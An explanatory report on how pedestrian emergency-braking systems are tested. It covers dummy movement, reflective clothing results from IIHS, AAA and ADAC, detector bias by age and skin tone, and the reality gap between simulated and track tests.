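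In another test, the pedestrian dummy emerged from behind a parked car. The test car stopped from 40 km/h with 3 centimetres to spare, but the team found that prediction added nothing, because the software could not observe the dummy before it emerged. The team did not use a predictive system in the test with a cyclist dummy, which could not turn its head, raise an arm, lean or change its pedalling pace.

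The predictive software showed its clearest measured gain when a dummy car merged into the test car's lane. It detected the lane change after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 seconds for a conventional method. The experiment provides no comparable figure for pedestrians.

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues concluded that the dummies' movements were "too rigid and linear", which made them easy to detect and predict. They also objected that the track was empty, that the car met only one dummy at a time, and that the dummy never responded to the car. They proposed several improvements:

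- dummies that bend forwards before they start walking, and turn their torsos
- less regular paths, with random variation, changes of speed and stops
- several dummies in one scene
- aborted crossings, in which a pedestrian appears but does not enter the road

To test real interaction, the team proposed putting real people in a simulated environment, where they can respond to a car without being in danger. The team had built a predictive system, so it stood to benefit from tests in which prediction improves the score. Even so, its results with the hidden pedestrian and the cyclist support the complaint that current tests offer little opportunity for prediction to help.

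### Does a fair test need a simple walk?

The main reason to keep the dummy's movement simple is repeatability. If the dummy hesitated longer for one car than for another, the difference in results might come from the dummy. Averaging out random variation takes many runs. A laboratory would need about 200 runs with each car to distinguish reliably between one that avoids 90 percent of collisions and one that avoids 80 percent. Euro NCAP normally does five runs per pedestrian scenario.

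But a movement can be complicated and still be repeatable, so the need for repeatability is a good argument against random movement but not against a scripted hesitation. Euro NCAP already has a test in which a dummy car drives ahead of the test car and then brakes at 4 m/s², staying within 0.5 km/h of a set speed profile. A laboratory could program a pedestrian dummy to walk to the kerb, pause for 0.8 seconds and step out, and do exactly the same for every car. Belt-driven platforms move only in a straight line, but self-propelled ones can also turn.

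This argument is stronger against a dummy that reacts to the car. If the dummy stops whenever the car has not slowed by a certain point, it will move differently for two cars that brake at different moments. The laboratory then can't give both cars the same encounter, even though it applies the same rule to each.

Developers could tune a car to a known script of dummy movements, so laboratories would do best to draw scripts at random from a large set, as they could with the dummy's appearance. Tests in which the dummy stops at the kerb instead of crossing would also need a different scoring rule, because the car should not brake hard in response. These tests would be valuable because they would reveal cars that brake early for everyone near the road, which do well in the current crossing tests.

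Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol adds some variety to its pedestrian crossing tests, but the dummy still walks in a straight line without hesitating or abandoning the crossing. Laboratories can make it walk up to 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower than usual, or tilt its path by up to 20 degrees. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also includes a run in which the dummy starts 3 metres from the collision point instead of 4, which gives the car's sensors about 0.7 seconds less to track its movement. In another run, a second dummy stands beside the path. The protocol lists changes in the target's acceleration as a possible variation only for braking cars and motorcycles.

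The variations in the dummy's speed, starting point and heading together account for 0.15 of the 5 points for pedestrian crossings, so carmakers have little to gain from handling them well. Euro NCAP may also run "true negative" scenarios, in which a car should not brake, but the protocol does not define them. The clause that allows them appears beside the criteria for head-on collisions between cars.

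## Clothing, body size and darkness

Pedestrian braking tests represent everyone on foot with two dummies, an adult man of median size and a child of six or seven. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), both dummies in its rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers, much as ISO recommends. Real pedestrians include road workers in reflective overalls, schoolchildren with bags on their backs and people in wheelchairs. Two dummies are enough only if a car's software recognises all of these people about as early as it recognises the dummies. Since January 2025, IIHS, AAA and ADAC have each published tests with a dummy in reflective clothing, and in all three, some cars that could brake for a dummy in the usual outfit did not respond to the reflective one.

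### What darkness takes away

On an unlit road, nearly all the light on a pedestrian comes from the car's headlamps, and it weakens with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 40 metres away receives a quarter as much light as one 20 metres away.

Low beams also point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers. In a typical European setting, the upper edge of the bright part of the beam drops by about 1 centimetre per metre. If the lamp is 65 centimetres above the road, that edge is 41 centimetres high, roughly knee height, when it reaches a pedestrian 24 metres away. The camera then records bright shins under a dim torso, whereas high beams light the whole figure.

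IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes how the institute drove eight small SUVs at a dummy on a covered track in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams. Some had one camera, some had two, some combined a camera with radar, and one had only radar. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) summarises IIHS's research, which found that cars using low beams at night respond later and slow less, on average, than they do by day or with high beams.

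Kidd and Spivey, who work at IIHS, tested whether pedestrians could solve the problem of darkness by wearing brighter clothing.

### Three SUVs and four outfits

The test cars were a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing while an adult dummy walked across from the near or the far side. Without braking, the car would have hit the dummy at a point a quarter of the way across the car's front.

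The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, around the limbs and major joints
- white clothes

The strips work because drivers recognise a walking person almost at once from a few bright marks moving like wrists, knees and ankles, even if the rest of the body is invisible.

Kidd and Spivey tested every outfit using low beams with no street lighting, with 10 lux at the crossing and with 20 lux, the level the US Federal Highway Administration recommends. They also tested the black outfit with high beams on the unlit road, which made 26 combinations in all. Each car made at most three runs per combination, and testing stopped early if two runs in a row showed almost no braking or an almost complete stop.

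The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent of its 59. The Forester hit it once in 53. IIHS published the average speed reductions:

| Car and street lighting, low beams | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
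| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence against the strips comes from the Mazda. It slowed for the black outfit at every light level, and at 20 lux it lost 84 percent of its speed, reducing the impact speed to about 6 km/h. With strips added to the same clothes, it did not slow at all. The Honda's results are weaker evidence because on the unlit road it did not respond to the dummy in any outfit. Only the runs with street lighting show that the strips or the jacket made the Honda perform worse.

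On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 53 percent when the dummy wore the jacket and by 30 percent when it wore plain black. The same jacket made another car perform worse. Pedestrians can't know which kind of car is coming when they choose what to wear.

Brighter clothes and more light did not reliably help either. White clothing made no difference to the Honda on the unlit road, and the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. That reversal may be due to chance, since each figure in the table comes from only about four to six runs. Kidd and Spivey did not test for statistical significance because they had so few cars and the cars differed so much.

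The Forester's single failure was probably worse than IIHS reported. IIHS states that the car still slowed by more than 80 percent in that run, but 82 percent is the average of all its runs with strips and 10 lux. The Forester made 53 runs in 26 combinations, so it evidently made two in each and a third in only one, presumably the one where it failed. That gives five runs with strips and 10 lux, counting both crossing directions. If four of them ended without a collision, an average of 82 percent means the car slowed by only about 10 percent in the fifth and hit the dummy at roughly 36 km/h. This would also explain the car's overall average of 98 percent, which would have been above 99 if the car had slowed by 82 percent in its worst run.

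All three cars had cameras. The Forester's braking system relies on a pair of them, while the Honda and the Mazda, which kept hitting the dummy, also had radar. The Joint Research Centre found that ordinary clothing hardly changes a person's radar echo. Thin strips probably don't change it much either, so the Honda and the Mazda presumably received a similar echo whatever the dummy wore. Their software must have required more than an echo before braking, most likely a camera image that it could classify as a person.

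In IIHS's separate night-time rating, the Forester had earned the best grade, "superior", and the CR-V the second-best, "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. The Forester and CR-V differed more in this experiment than a buyer would have expected from their grades. The Forester stopped almost every time, and the CR-V hit the dummy in five runs out of six.

### Four cars by day and by night

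IIHS's strips resembled the pattern on road workers' clothing, but real work clothes have the strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. AAA therefore dressed its dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met Class 3 of the American standard for high-visibility clothing. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports the results for a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3.

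The adult dummy, made by 4activeSystems, walked across the car's path at 5 km/h, on course to meet the middle of the bumper. The car drove at 40 km/h at night, with low beams on and no street lighting. When the car sounded its collision warning, the driver released the accelerator within half a second but did not brake. Each car made five valid runs in each of four conditions.

| Runs without contact, out of five | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility |
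|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

AAA ran the same night test in 2019 on earlier versions of these four models. All of them hit the dummy in all four runs, without a warning or any braking. In 2025, the cars avoided the dummy in standard clothes in 12 of 20 night runs (60 percent).

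That is a large improvement, but during those six years carmakers knew roughly what the dummy would be wearing. IIHS says they have been working on darkness because its ratings now emphasise night-time performance. The high-visibility runs give some idea of whether the cars got better at recognising pedestrians in general or only the dummy in its usual clothes. The Camry, the Malibu and the Tesla kept their gains with the high-visibility outfit, which the ratings don't use. The Accord lost all of its gains and hit the dummy at full speed five times without a warning, as its predecessor had in 2019.

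Together, the four cars avoided 13 of 20 collisions when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing and 12 when it wore standard clothes, so a reader who saw only these totals would conclude that the clothing made no difference.

Each condition had only five runs. The Accord reacted in three of the runs with standard clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If clothing had no effect, all three reactions would still fall in the standard runs one time in twelve. The CR-V, another Honda, also failed to brake for either reflective outfit in IIHS's tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

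The Accord also warned its driver later in the dark. By day, it gave the warning about 18 metres from the dummy in standard clothes. At night, in the three runs where it reacted, it gave the warning 7 to 11 metres away. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs 6.3 metres to stop even with ideal brakes. In the run with the latest warning, the Accord began braking just under 6 metres away and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

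The Malibu's improvement from one avoidance to three is less meaningful. It warned earlier when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, at 14 metres on average instead of 11, but it did not brake earlier. In one of those runs it warned at almost 16 metres, braked only at 6.5 metres and hit the dummy at 33 km/h. Its software apparently detected something sooner but did not determine any sooner that braking was needed.

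In daylight, with standard clothes, the Tesla never applied its emergency brakes. It warned the driver about 25 metres away, the driver lifted off the accelerator, and the electric motor slowed the car gently, at about 0.2 g. In three runs this gave the dummy time to walk clear, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. In the other two, the warning came about 2.4 metres later on average and the car hit the dummy at 26 km/h. AAA says the emergency brakes weren't applied because the motor's braking was sufficient to avoid impact, but that doesn't explain the two runs in which the car hit the dummy.

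The three avoidances in the table partly reflect AAA's instructions to its driver, because a driver who kept a foot on the accelerator would have got a different result. The Tesla applied its emergency brakes in all ten night runs and in all five daytime runs with high-visibility clothes, but always within 5 metres of the dummy. In daylight the gap was sometimes as little as 4 centimetres. The car had clearly detected the dummy long before, so the late braking reflects a choice about when the system should intervene rather than a failure to recognise a person.

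### Work clothes and school bags

ADAC published a similar test on 27 October 2026 and called the result a dangerous safety gap in its press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). The six cars tested were a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra (Hesse, *ADAC-Studie*, 2026).

ADAC tested six cars in the dark. All six braked in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary reflective vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective work clothing. All six also recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes recognised a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

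The runs followed Euro NCAP's night tests, except that ADAC first worked out a separate reference speed for each car. The results therefore can't be used to rank the cars, because a car that failed at a high speed might have passed at the lower speed where another car passed.

The design is better suited to testing whether a change of clothes makes the same car perform worse, but how ADAC chose the reference speeds matters. If it used the highest speed at which each car could still avoid the dummy in dark clothes, that choice guaranteed success with dark clothes. Every car would also have been at its limit, so a delay of a tenth of a second would cause a collision. This could explain some of the late reactions, but it would not easily explain why some cars did not react at all.

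The reflective child dummy also wore reflective clothes and carried a school bag, while the dark one had neither. A bag considerably changes a small figure's outline, especially from the side. Testing the dummy once with a plain bag and once with reflective clothes but no bag would separate the two effects.

ADAC suspects that the fault lies in how the software classifies road users, not in the sensors. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, adds that reflectors low on the body caused the trouble and that software updates could improve cars already on the road. ADAC's suspicion is reasonable, since the Mercedes shows that a production car can cope. But ADAC tested the cars from outside, and reflective clothes may still cause glare in a camera that can record a child in dark clothes.

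Neither Hesse nor Auto24 reports a reply from any of the manufacturers. A software update would allow a good test of ADAC's explanation, because the laboratory could repeat the same run with the same sensors.

Reflective vests remain worth wearing because human drivers still do most of the braking. ADAC advises pedestrians to keep wearing reflective clothing because it makes them far easier for drivers to see.

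### Why strips might hide a person

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. The effect works only if the lamp and the observer's eye are close together, according to Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine. A car's camera usually sits behind the top of the windscreen, near the driver's eyes, so it receives similar glare.

Nobody outside the manufacturers has shown how the cars process the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have treated them as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". On this account, the strips show up as short bright bars, while the cloth between them is too dark to see. A detector trained to recognize a head above a torso above two legs would detect none of these parts.

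Glare could also spoil the image itself. If white cloth sends 20 times as much light to the camera as black cloth, and a reflective strip sends 40 times as much as white cloth, the strip is 800 times as bright as the black cloth beside it. A simple image with 256 levels of brightness cannot record both. An exposure that suits the strip makes the cloth come out black, while one that suits the cloth turns the strip into a white patch that may spill into neighbouring pixels. Car cameras usually combine several exposures to reduce this problem, so it probably matters more in some models than others.

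A third possibility, also conjecture, is that software tuned to ignore roadside reflectors also ignores reflective ankle bands. Roadside posts, signs and barriers carry the same reflective material, often close to the ground. Braking for every bright mark in the dark would produce many false alarms, so developers have good reason to make the software ignore such marks.

The track results narrow the possible explanations a little. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothes every time, so the colour and cut of the clothes alone did not cause its failures. It had trouble only when headlamps provided the light. The Mazda CX-5 did better with a large reflective jacket than with a few narrow strips. If glare alone were to blame, the jacket should have caused more trouble, because it reflects more light. A broken outline explains the Mazda's results better, but not why the CR-V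 also failed to respond to the dummy in the jacket.

A broken outline would also fit ADAC's results, because an ordinary vest leaves the torso as one bright shape, while work clothing adds bands further down. Low beams may break up the outline more, since they shine most strongly on those lower bands.

A laboratory could separate the explanations cheaply by replacing the reflective strips with matt white tape of the same width in the same places, and lighting the dummy well enough for the tape to stand out. White tape divides up the figure without producing glare. If a car fails to respond to the dummy whichever strips it wears, the divided outline is the problem. If the car fails only with the reflective strips, the more likely cause is their brightness or the way the software treats reflectors.

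The standards for reflective clothing offer no protection here, because they are meant to make wearers visible to people. The European standard for children's vests, EN 17353, requires that the vest be visible from all sides and show a recognisable human silhouette. Autotouring reports that when motoring clubs including ADAC tested 25 vests, 13 did not comply. Even when a vest does comply, a camera's software may not recognise the silhouette that a person would.

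### A dummy in a vest is still a dummy

All three organisations tested a dummy in different clothes. Their results show that some braking systems are sensitive to clothing. They don't directly show how the systems would respond to a person in the same clothes, who has a real face and hair, swings both arms and has a less regular gait.

A detector's confidence is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is its score. Suppose a dummy in dark clothes scores 2, or 88 percent confidence, and reflective strips lower the score by 3 points. The dummy then scores −1, or 27 percent, and a detector with a threshold of 60 percent misses it. Now suppose a real person scores 2 points higher than the dummy because of the arms and face. The strips lower the person's score by the same 3 points, from 4 to 1, which is 73 percent, so the detector still reports a pedestrian. If the person instead scores lower than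 the dummy before the strips are added, the car could miss people in clothes in which it would detect the dummy.

Clothing tests still rest on a weaker assumption than ordinary ratings do. A rating assumes that the dummy is as recognisable as a person. A comparison between two outfits on the same dummy assumes only that the outfit that makes the dummy easier to recognise would do the same for a person. This seems likely for strips, which cover the same joints on both. It is less certain for anything that depends on movement, because strips on a real road worker's wrists would swing, while most dummies hold their arms still.

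Kidd and Spivey warn that a detailed specification for the dummy may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly, and they recommend that testing organisations add other clothing. AAA makes a similar recommendation to regulators and standards bodies. The main objection is that testing four outfits instead of one would take four times as many runs, and Euro NCAP already limits its laboratories to a small random selection. A laboratory could avoid the extra runs by drawing one outfit at random for each car, as it could with the dummy's other features.

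Testers could also vary the weather, which Euro NCAP's track checks leave out. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by the dummy maker 4activeSystems, describes an ADAC study in a hall run by the engineering company AVL, where staff can produce heavy rain and dense fog repeatably.

### People the two figures leave out

A laboratory can change a dummy's clothes in a few minutes, but no track programme has published comparable tests of cars against figures of different ages, skin tones and builds. Most evidence on those differences comes from researchers who ran detection software on recorded street scenes. These studies use images of real people, but the software usually comes from universities or public collections rather than from a car on sale.

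The most consistent finding is that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* found this in all 24 detectors it tested, though its test set contained few children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, used a far larger dataset with more than 20,000 age labels. The eight detectors they tested missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Neither study found much difference between men and women overall.

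The findings on skin tone are less settled. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, divided pedestrians in American driving footage into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. Standard detectors did worse on the darker-skinned group, and neither time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. Li and colleagues at first reported a gap of 7.5 percentage points, but the revised version they published as *Bias Behind the Wheel* emphasized age instead.

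One reason for caution about a gap in detection between skin tones is that the researchers could label skin tone for only about 3,500 people, far fewer than for age. A distant, clothed pedestrian often shows too little skin in the picture for a human to judge. A detector works from the same few pixels, so a gap may reflect other differences between the groups, such as where and in what light they were filmed. A person whom the software misses is in equal danger whatever the cause. A test with a dummy of a single skin shade could not reveal a difference in detection between skin tones.

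Researchers have studied wheelchair users less. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, has described showing several learning systems for automated vehicles a recording of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The systems' output was to drive on, which would have hit her. After their developers trained them on more pictures of wheelchair users, they gave the same output with greater confidence. Treviranus suspects that they had learned which way wheelchairs normally go. This is an anecdote about experimental software, without published figures, but it points to a problem that more data does not always fix, because extra examples of typical wheelchair users can make a system more confident in a wrong decision about an unusual one. A test with only the two standard figures would not detect this problem.

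Geometry gives a rough estimate of how body size affects detection distance. A figure's height in a camera image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. If a detector needs the figure to be a certain number of pixels tall and recognises a 1.80-metre dummy at 40 metres, it will recognise a 1.50-metre adult at 33 metres and a 1.15-metre child at 26 metres. In a daylight crossing at 40 km/h, either distance leaves the car plenty of room to stop.

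At night the margin can disappear. The Accord first reacted to AAA's adult dummy at 11 metres or less. If a car recognises a tall adult at 10 metres, the same rule gives 8.3 metres for the shorter adult and 6.4 for the child, and even ideal brakes need 6.3 metres to stop the car. Real detectors do not follow such a simple rule, and a stout person may be easier to detect than a thin one of the same height. But a test with one adult figure measures the system when it has the most pixels, and a short person in the dark gives it fewer pixels and less light.

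## Simulated pedestrians and virtual tests

Testing a car against people of ten heights, in forty outfits and under five levels of light requires 2,000 runs at a single speed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that each run with a dummy on a Californian test track took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 2,000 runs would take more than 300 hours. Computers can simulate many runs in parallel, without a track or a dummy to reassemble.

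A simulated pedestrian is also a surrogate. Engineers call the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real event the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that this gap can cause. A simulation that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the simulated car stops where the real one would hit someone. The opposite error is a false alarm, a simulated failure that does not happen with the real car. False alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to make the car brake too early.

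An overall rate of agreement can hide both errors. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, only 2 percent of 1,294 cases were unsafe. If the real car also failed in 2 percent of such cases, a simulator in which every run passed would match the real results 98 percent of the time but miss every failure.

### From rendered pictures to a real car

Many times a second, a simulator moves the pedestrian, computes what each sensor would record, passes this to the driving software and applies the software's commands to a model of the car. Engineers call this closed-loop testing because the car's new position changes what the sensors record next.

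Errors can enter at every step. A rendered pedestrian, like a dummy, may lack a cue that the car's detector relies on. A simple radar model might give the pedestrian a constant echo, although a real person's echo fades and recovers as the car approaches. The model of the car can also be wrong. If its brakes are 10 percent stronger than the real ones, a simulated car travelling at 40 km/h might stop just short of the pedestrian. The real car, braking at the same point, would then hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h.

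Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. The usual names for these test modes indicate roughly how much of the test is real, but different laboratories use the same name for different set-ups.

| Test mode | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Driving logic, sensors, car and surroundings |
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software | Sensors, car and surroundings |
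| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some of the equipment, such as the control computer | Inputs to that equipment and the surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical car | Some or all of the surroundings |
| Mixed reality | The car and most of its sensor data | Objects inserted into that data |

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data. Using a real car avoids errors from modelling the brakes, but it introduces a delay, because the computer must measure the car's position before it can draw the pedestrian in the right place. If the picture is 50 milliseconds old and the car is travelling at 40 km/h, the pedestrian appears 56 centimetres too far away, which can turn a pass into a failure.

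### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018, selected from 4,195 publications, to find out how researchers deal with the reality gap. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap. Only 12 dealt with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, compared with 50 on the realism of other traffic, and only six tested automatic emergency braking.

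Of the 235 studies, 222 (94 percent) reported some form of validation or measurement, but the measurements were usually narrow. The review sorted the main ones into four families: what the sensors or perception system produced, how the driving system behaved, how the vehicle moved, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, and three covered all four. Thirty-four studies reported safety outcomes.

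Narrow measurement is a problem because a difference in a picture matters to a test only if it changes what the car does in a way that alters the result. More realistic skin may not change the car's braking at all, while a small timing error may reverse the result of a run near the limit. A study that measures only the pictures can't distinguish these cases. Even a study that reports all four families may not have traced an error from one to the next, and the review did not count how many studies had.

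Many studies used recordings from real drives, which are good for checking whether a simulated lidar returns the right points. But they don't guarantee a realistic test, because a recording doesn't change with what the simulated car does. If the recorded car kept its speed but the simulated car brakes fully, after one second the simulated car is 4.9 metres behind, and the recorded pictures show the pedestrian 4.9 metres too close.

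One type of measurement can be enough for a narrow question, so the figure of 61 is not a count of good studies. The review left out industrial reports, so carmakers may have better comparisons that they have not published. But readers can rarely tell from the published evidence whether a more realistic simulation also gave more accurate test results.

### One small car in four test modes

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same driving tasks in software simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop testing, mixed reality and real driving. Their small model car had a camera and a depth sensor that works like a short-range lidar. It drove around an indoor track and had to avoid stationary obstacles, while a motion-capture system recorded its position 100 times a second.

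The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera pictures directly into steering and speed commands. It was trained on about 180,000 real pictures of the first room. The other used the depth sensor to locate obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the room but its driving system received only simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality tests, the system received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. The team built three courses: an easy one, a harder one with obstacles on and just after a bend, and one in an unfamiliar room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

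| Failed runs | Real driving | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
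| Depth system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Software simulation gave false alarms for the camera system on the hard course and false confidence in the new room, so making the simulation uniformly harder would not have corrected it. A developer who had tested only on the easy course would have found perfect agreement and missed both problems.

The team attributes the false alarms to simulated pictures that differed too much from the real ones the network had learned from. It suggests that, in the new room, the simulation left out the visual changes that confused the real car. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the simulated pictures were unfamiliar to the network in both rooms. The layout of the courses probably mattered too.

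The depth system's four failures can be traced more clearly to late or faulty detection, which the clean simulated depth data had hidden. When the team bypassed the system's perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course, as the simulated car had.

Putting a real car in the loop almost eliminated errors in how the car moved, for example in left turns, where the simulated car's turning radius was 45 percent too small. That improvement was almost guaranteed, since the same physical car carried out the commands. But the pictures were still simulated, and the camera system again failed in all five runs on the hard course.

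Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as real driving on every course, and the depth system hit an obstacle at the same place in both. With so few runs, a match could partly be luck, since four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16 to 84 percent. But the camera system failed every run with simulated pictures and none with real ones, which is hard to explain by chance. Anwar and colleagues' comparison of digital dummies in real pictures and in rendered scenes also suggests that the type of picture affects the results.

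This experiment included no pedestrians, and inserting one would be harder than inserting a stationary box. With one obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, the overlap between the virtual and real obstacles scored 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. With two obstacles side by side at 1.6 metres, the score fell to 0.29, partly because the match was worse towards the edges of the picture, where pedestrians usually enter. The software also pasted virtual objects on top of the camera picture, so a real parked car could not have hidden a virtual child unless the simulator had a model of the car too.

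The team expects full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though not to the same degree. The rendering was not photorealistic, which probably made the errors larger than they would be with a better simulator.

### Two simulators and a track in 2020

Two older studies tested pedestrian scenarios more directly. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and pace to find dangerous encounters.

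The program produced 400 encounters in each simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. The team called an encounter unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. The team then repeated every encounter in the other simulator.

| Unsafe encounters found in | Unsafe in the other simulator | Pedestrian detected, still a near miss or collision | No longer a near miss or collision |
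|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan (229) | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC (236) | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only a third of the unsafe encounters from PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 90 percent of those from Pro-SiVIC were also unsafe in PreScan. Most of the disagreement came from movement rather than recognition. In 106 cases, the car and pedestrian no longer came close enough for the encounter to count as dangerous, although both simulations started from matching settings. The default pedestrians also looked different, with a man swinging his arms in one simulator and a woman pumping hers like a sprinter in the other.

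The simulators probably disagreed more than they would on ordinary traffic, because the search targeted encounters where small changes decide the outcome. But those are also the encounters testers care about. The only weakness found consistently was that the system missed the pedestrian in every encounter above 72 km/h. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators. When two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because both make the same mistake.

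Fremont and colleagues compared a simulation with a physical test. Their automated car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked out, paused for one to three seconds and walked on. Euro NCAP's crossing tests leave out this kind of scripted hesitation. The team built a digital copy of the test track, simulated 1,294 versions of the encounter and ran seven of them on the real track with a dummy made by 4activeSystems. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

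| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulation was useful for choosing track tests. If its results were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred, assuming the runs were independent. The simulation was much less accurate about distances. In one case, the simulated minimum distance was 4.8 metres, but five track runs gave distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres.

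Some of that variation came from the track equipment, because the dummy's platform could not start automatically and someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. The driving software also behaved differently when the team repeated identical simulations. A single track run would have been a poor check on the simulation, because the next run could have given a very different distance.

The reference for this simulation was a dummy, which is itself a stand-in for a person. In the run that ended in a collision, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. It might have failed to detect a person too, or the dummy might have been harder to recognise. Adjusting the simulated pedestrian until it reproduced this failure would make it a better model of the dummy, but not necessarily of a person.

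### A pedestrian who waits for a gap

Simulated pedestrians can react to the car, which a repeatable dummy test largely rules out. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) studied how much this changes a test. They used CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. Its standard pedestrian walks to a set destination, up to a maximum speed, with only simple avoidance of anything nearby. It does not predict the car's movement or decide whether there is time to cross.

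The team replaced it with COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive an approaching car, decide whether to cross, and start walking. The simulated pedestrians differ in their abilities and habits, and the same one may decide differently on another occasion. Its developers had checked the model against encounters between real people in linked driving and walking simulators.

In the test, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The team ran each situation 20 times with each of two car controllers, CARLA's own and the more sophisticated open-source system Autoware.

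The car collided with the standard pedestrian several times, mostly when it started 10 or 14 seconds away, but never with the human-like pedestrian. Hard braking (more than 2.5 m/s²) was also rarer with the human-like pedestrian. When the car started 6 seconds away, CARLA's controller braked hard in over 80 percent of runs with the standard pedestrian, but the rate never exceeded 20 percent with the human-like one. The human-like pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10 percent of runs at 6 seconds and nearly all runs at 18. People also tend to cross first more often when they have more time.

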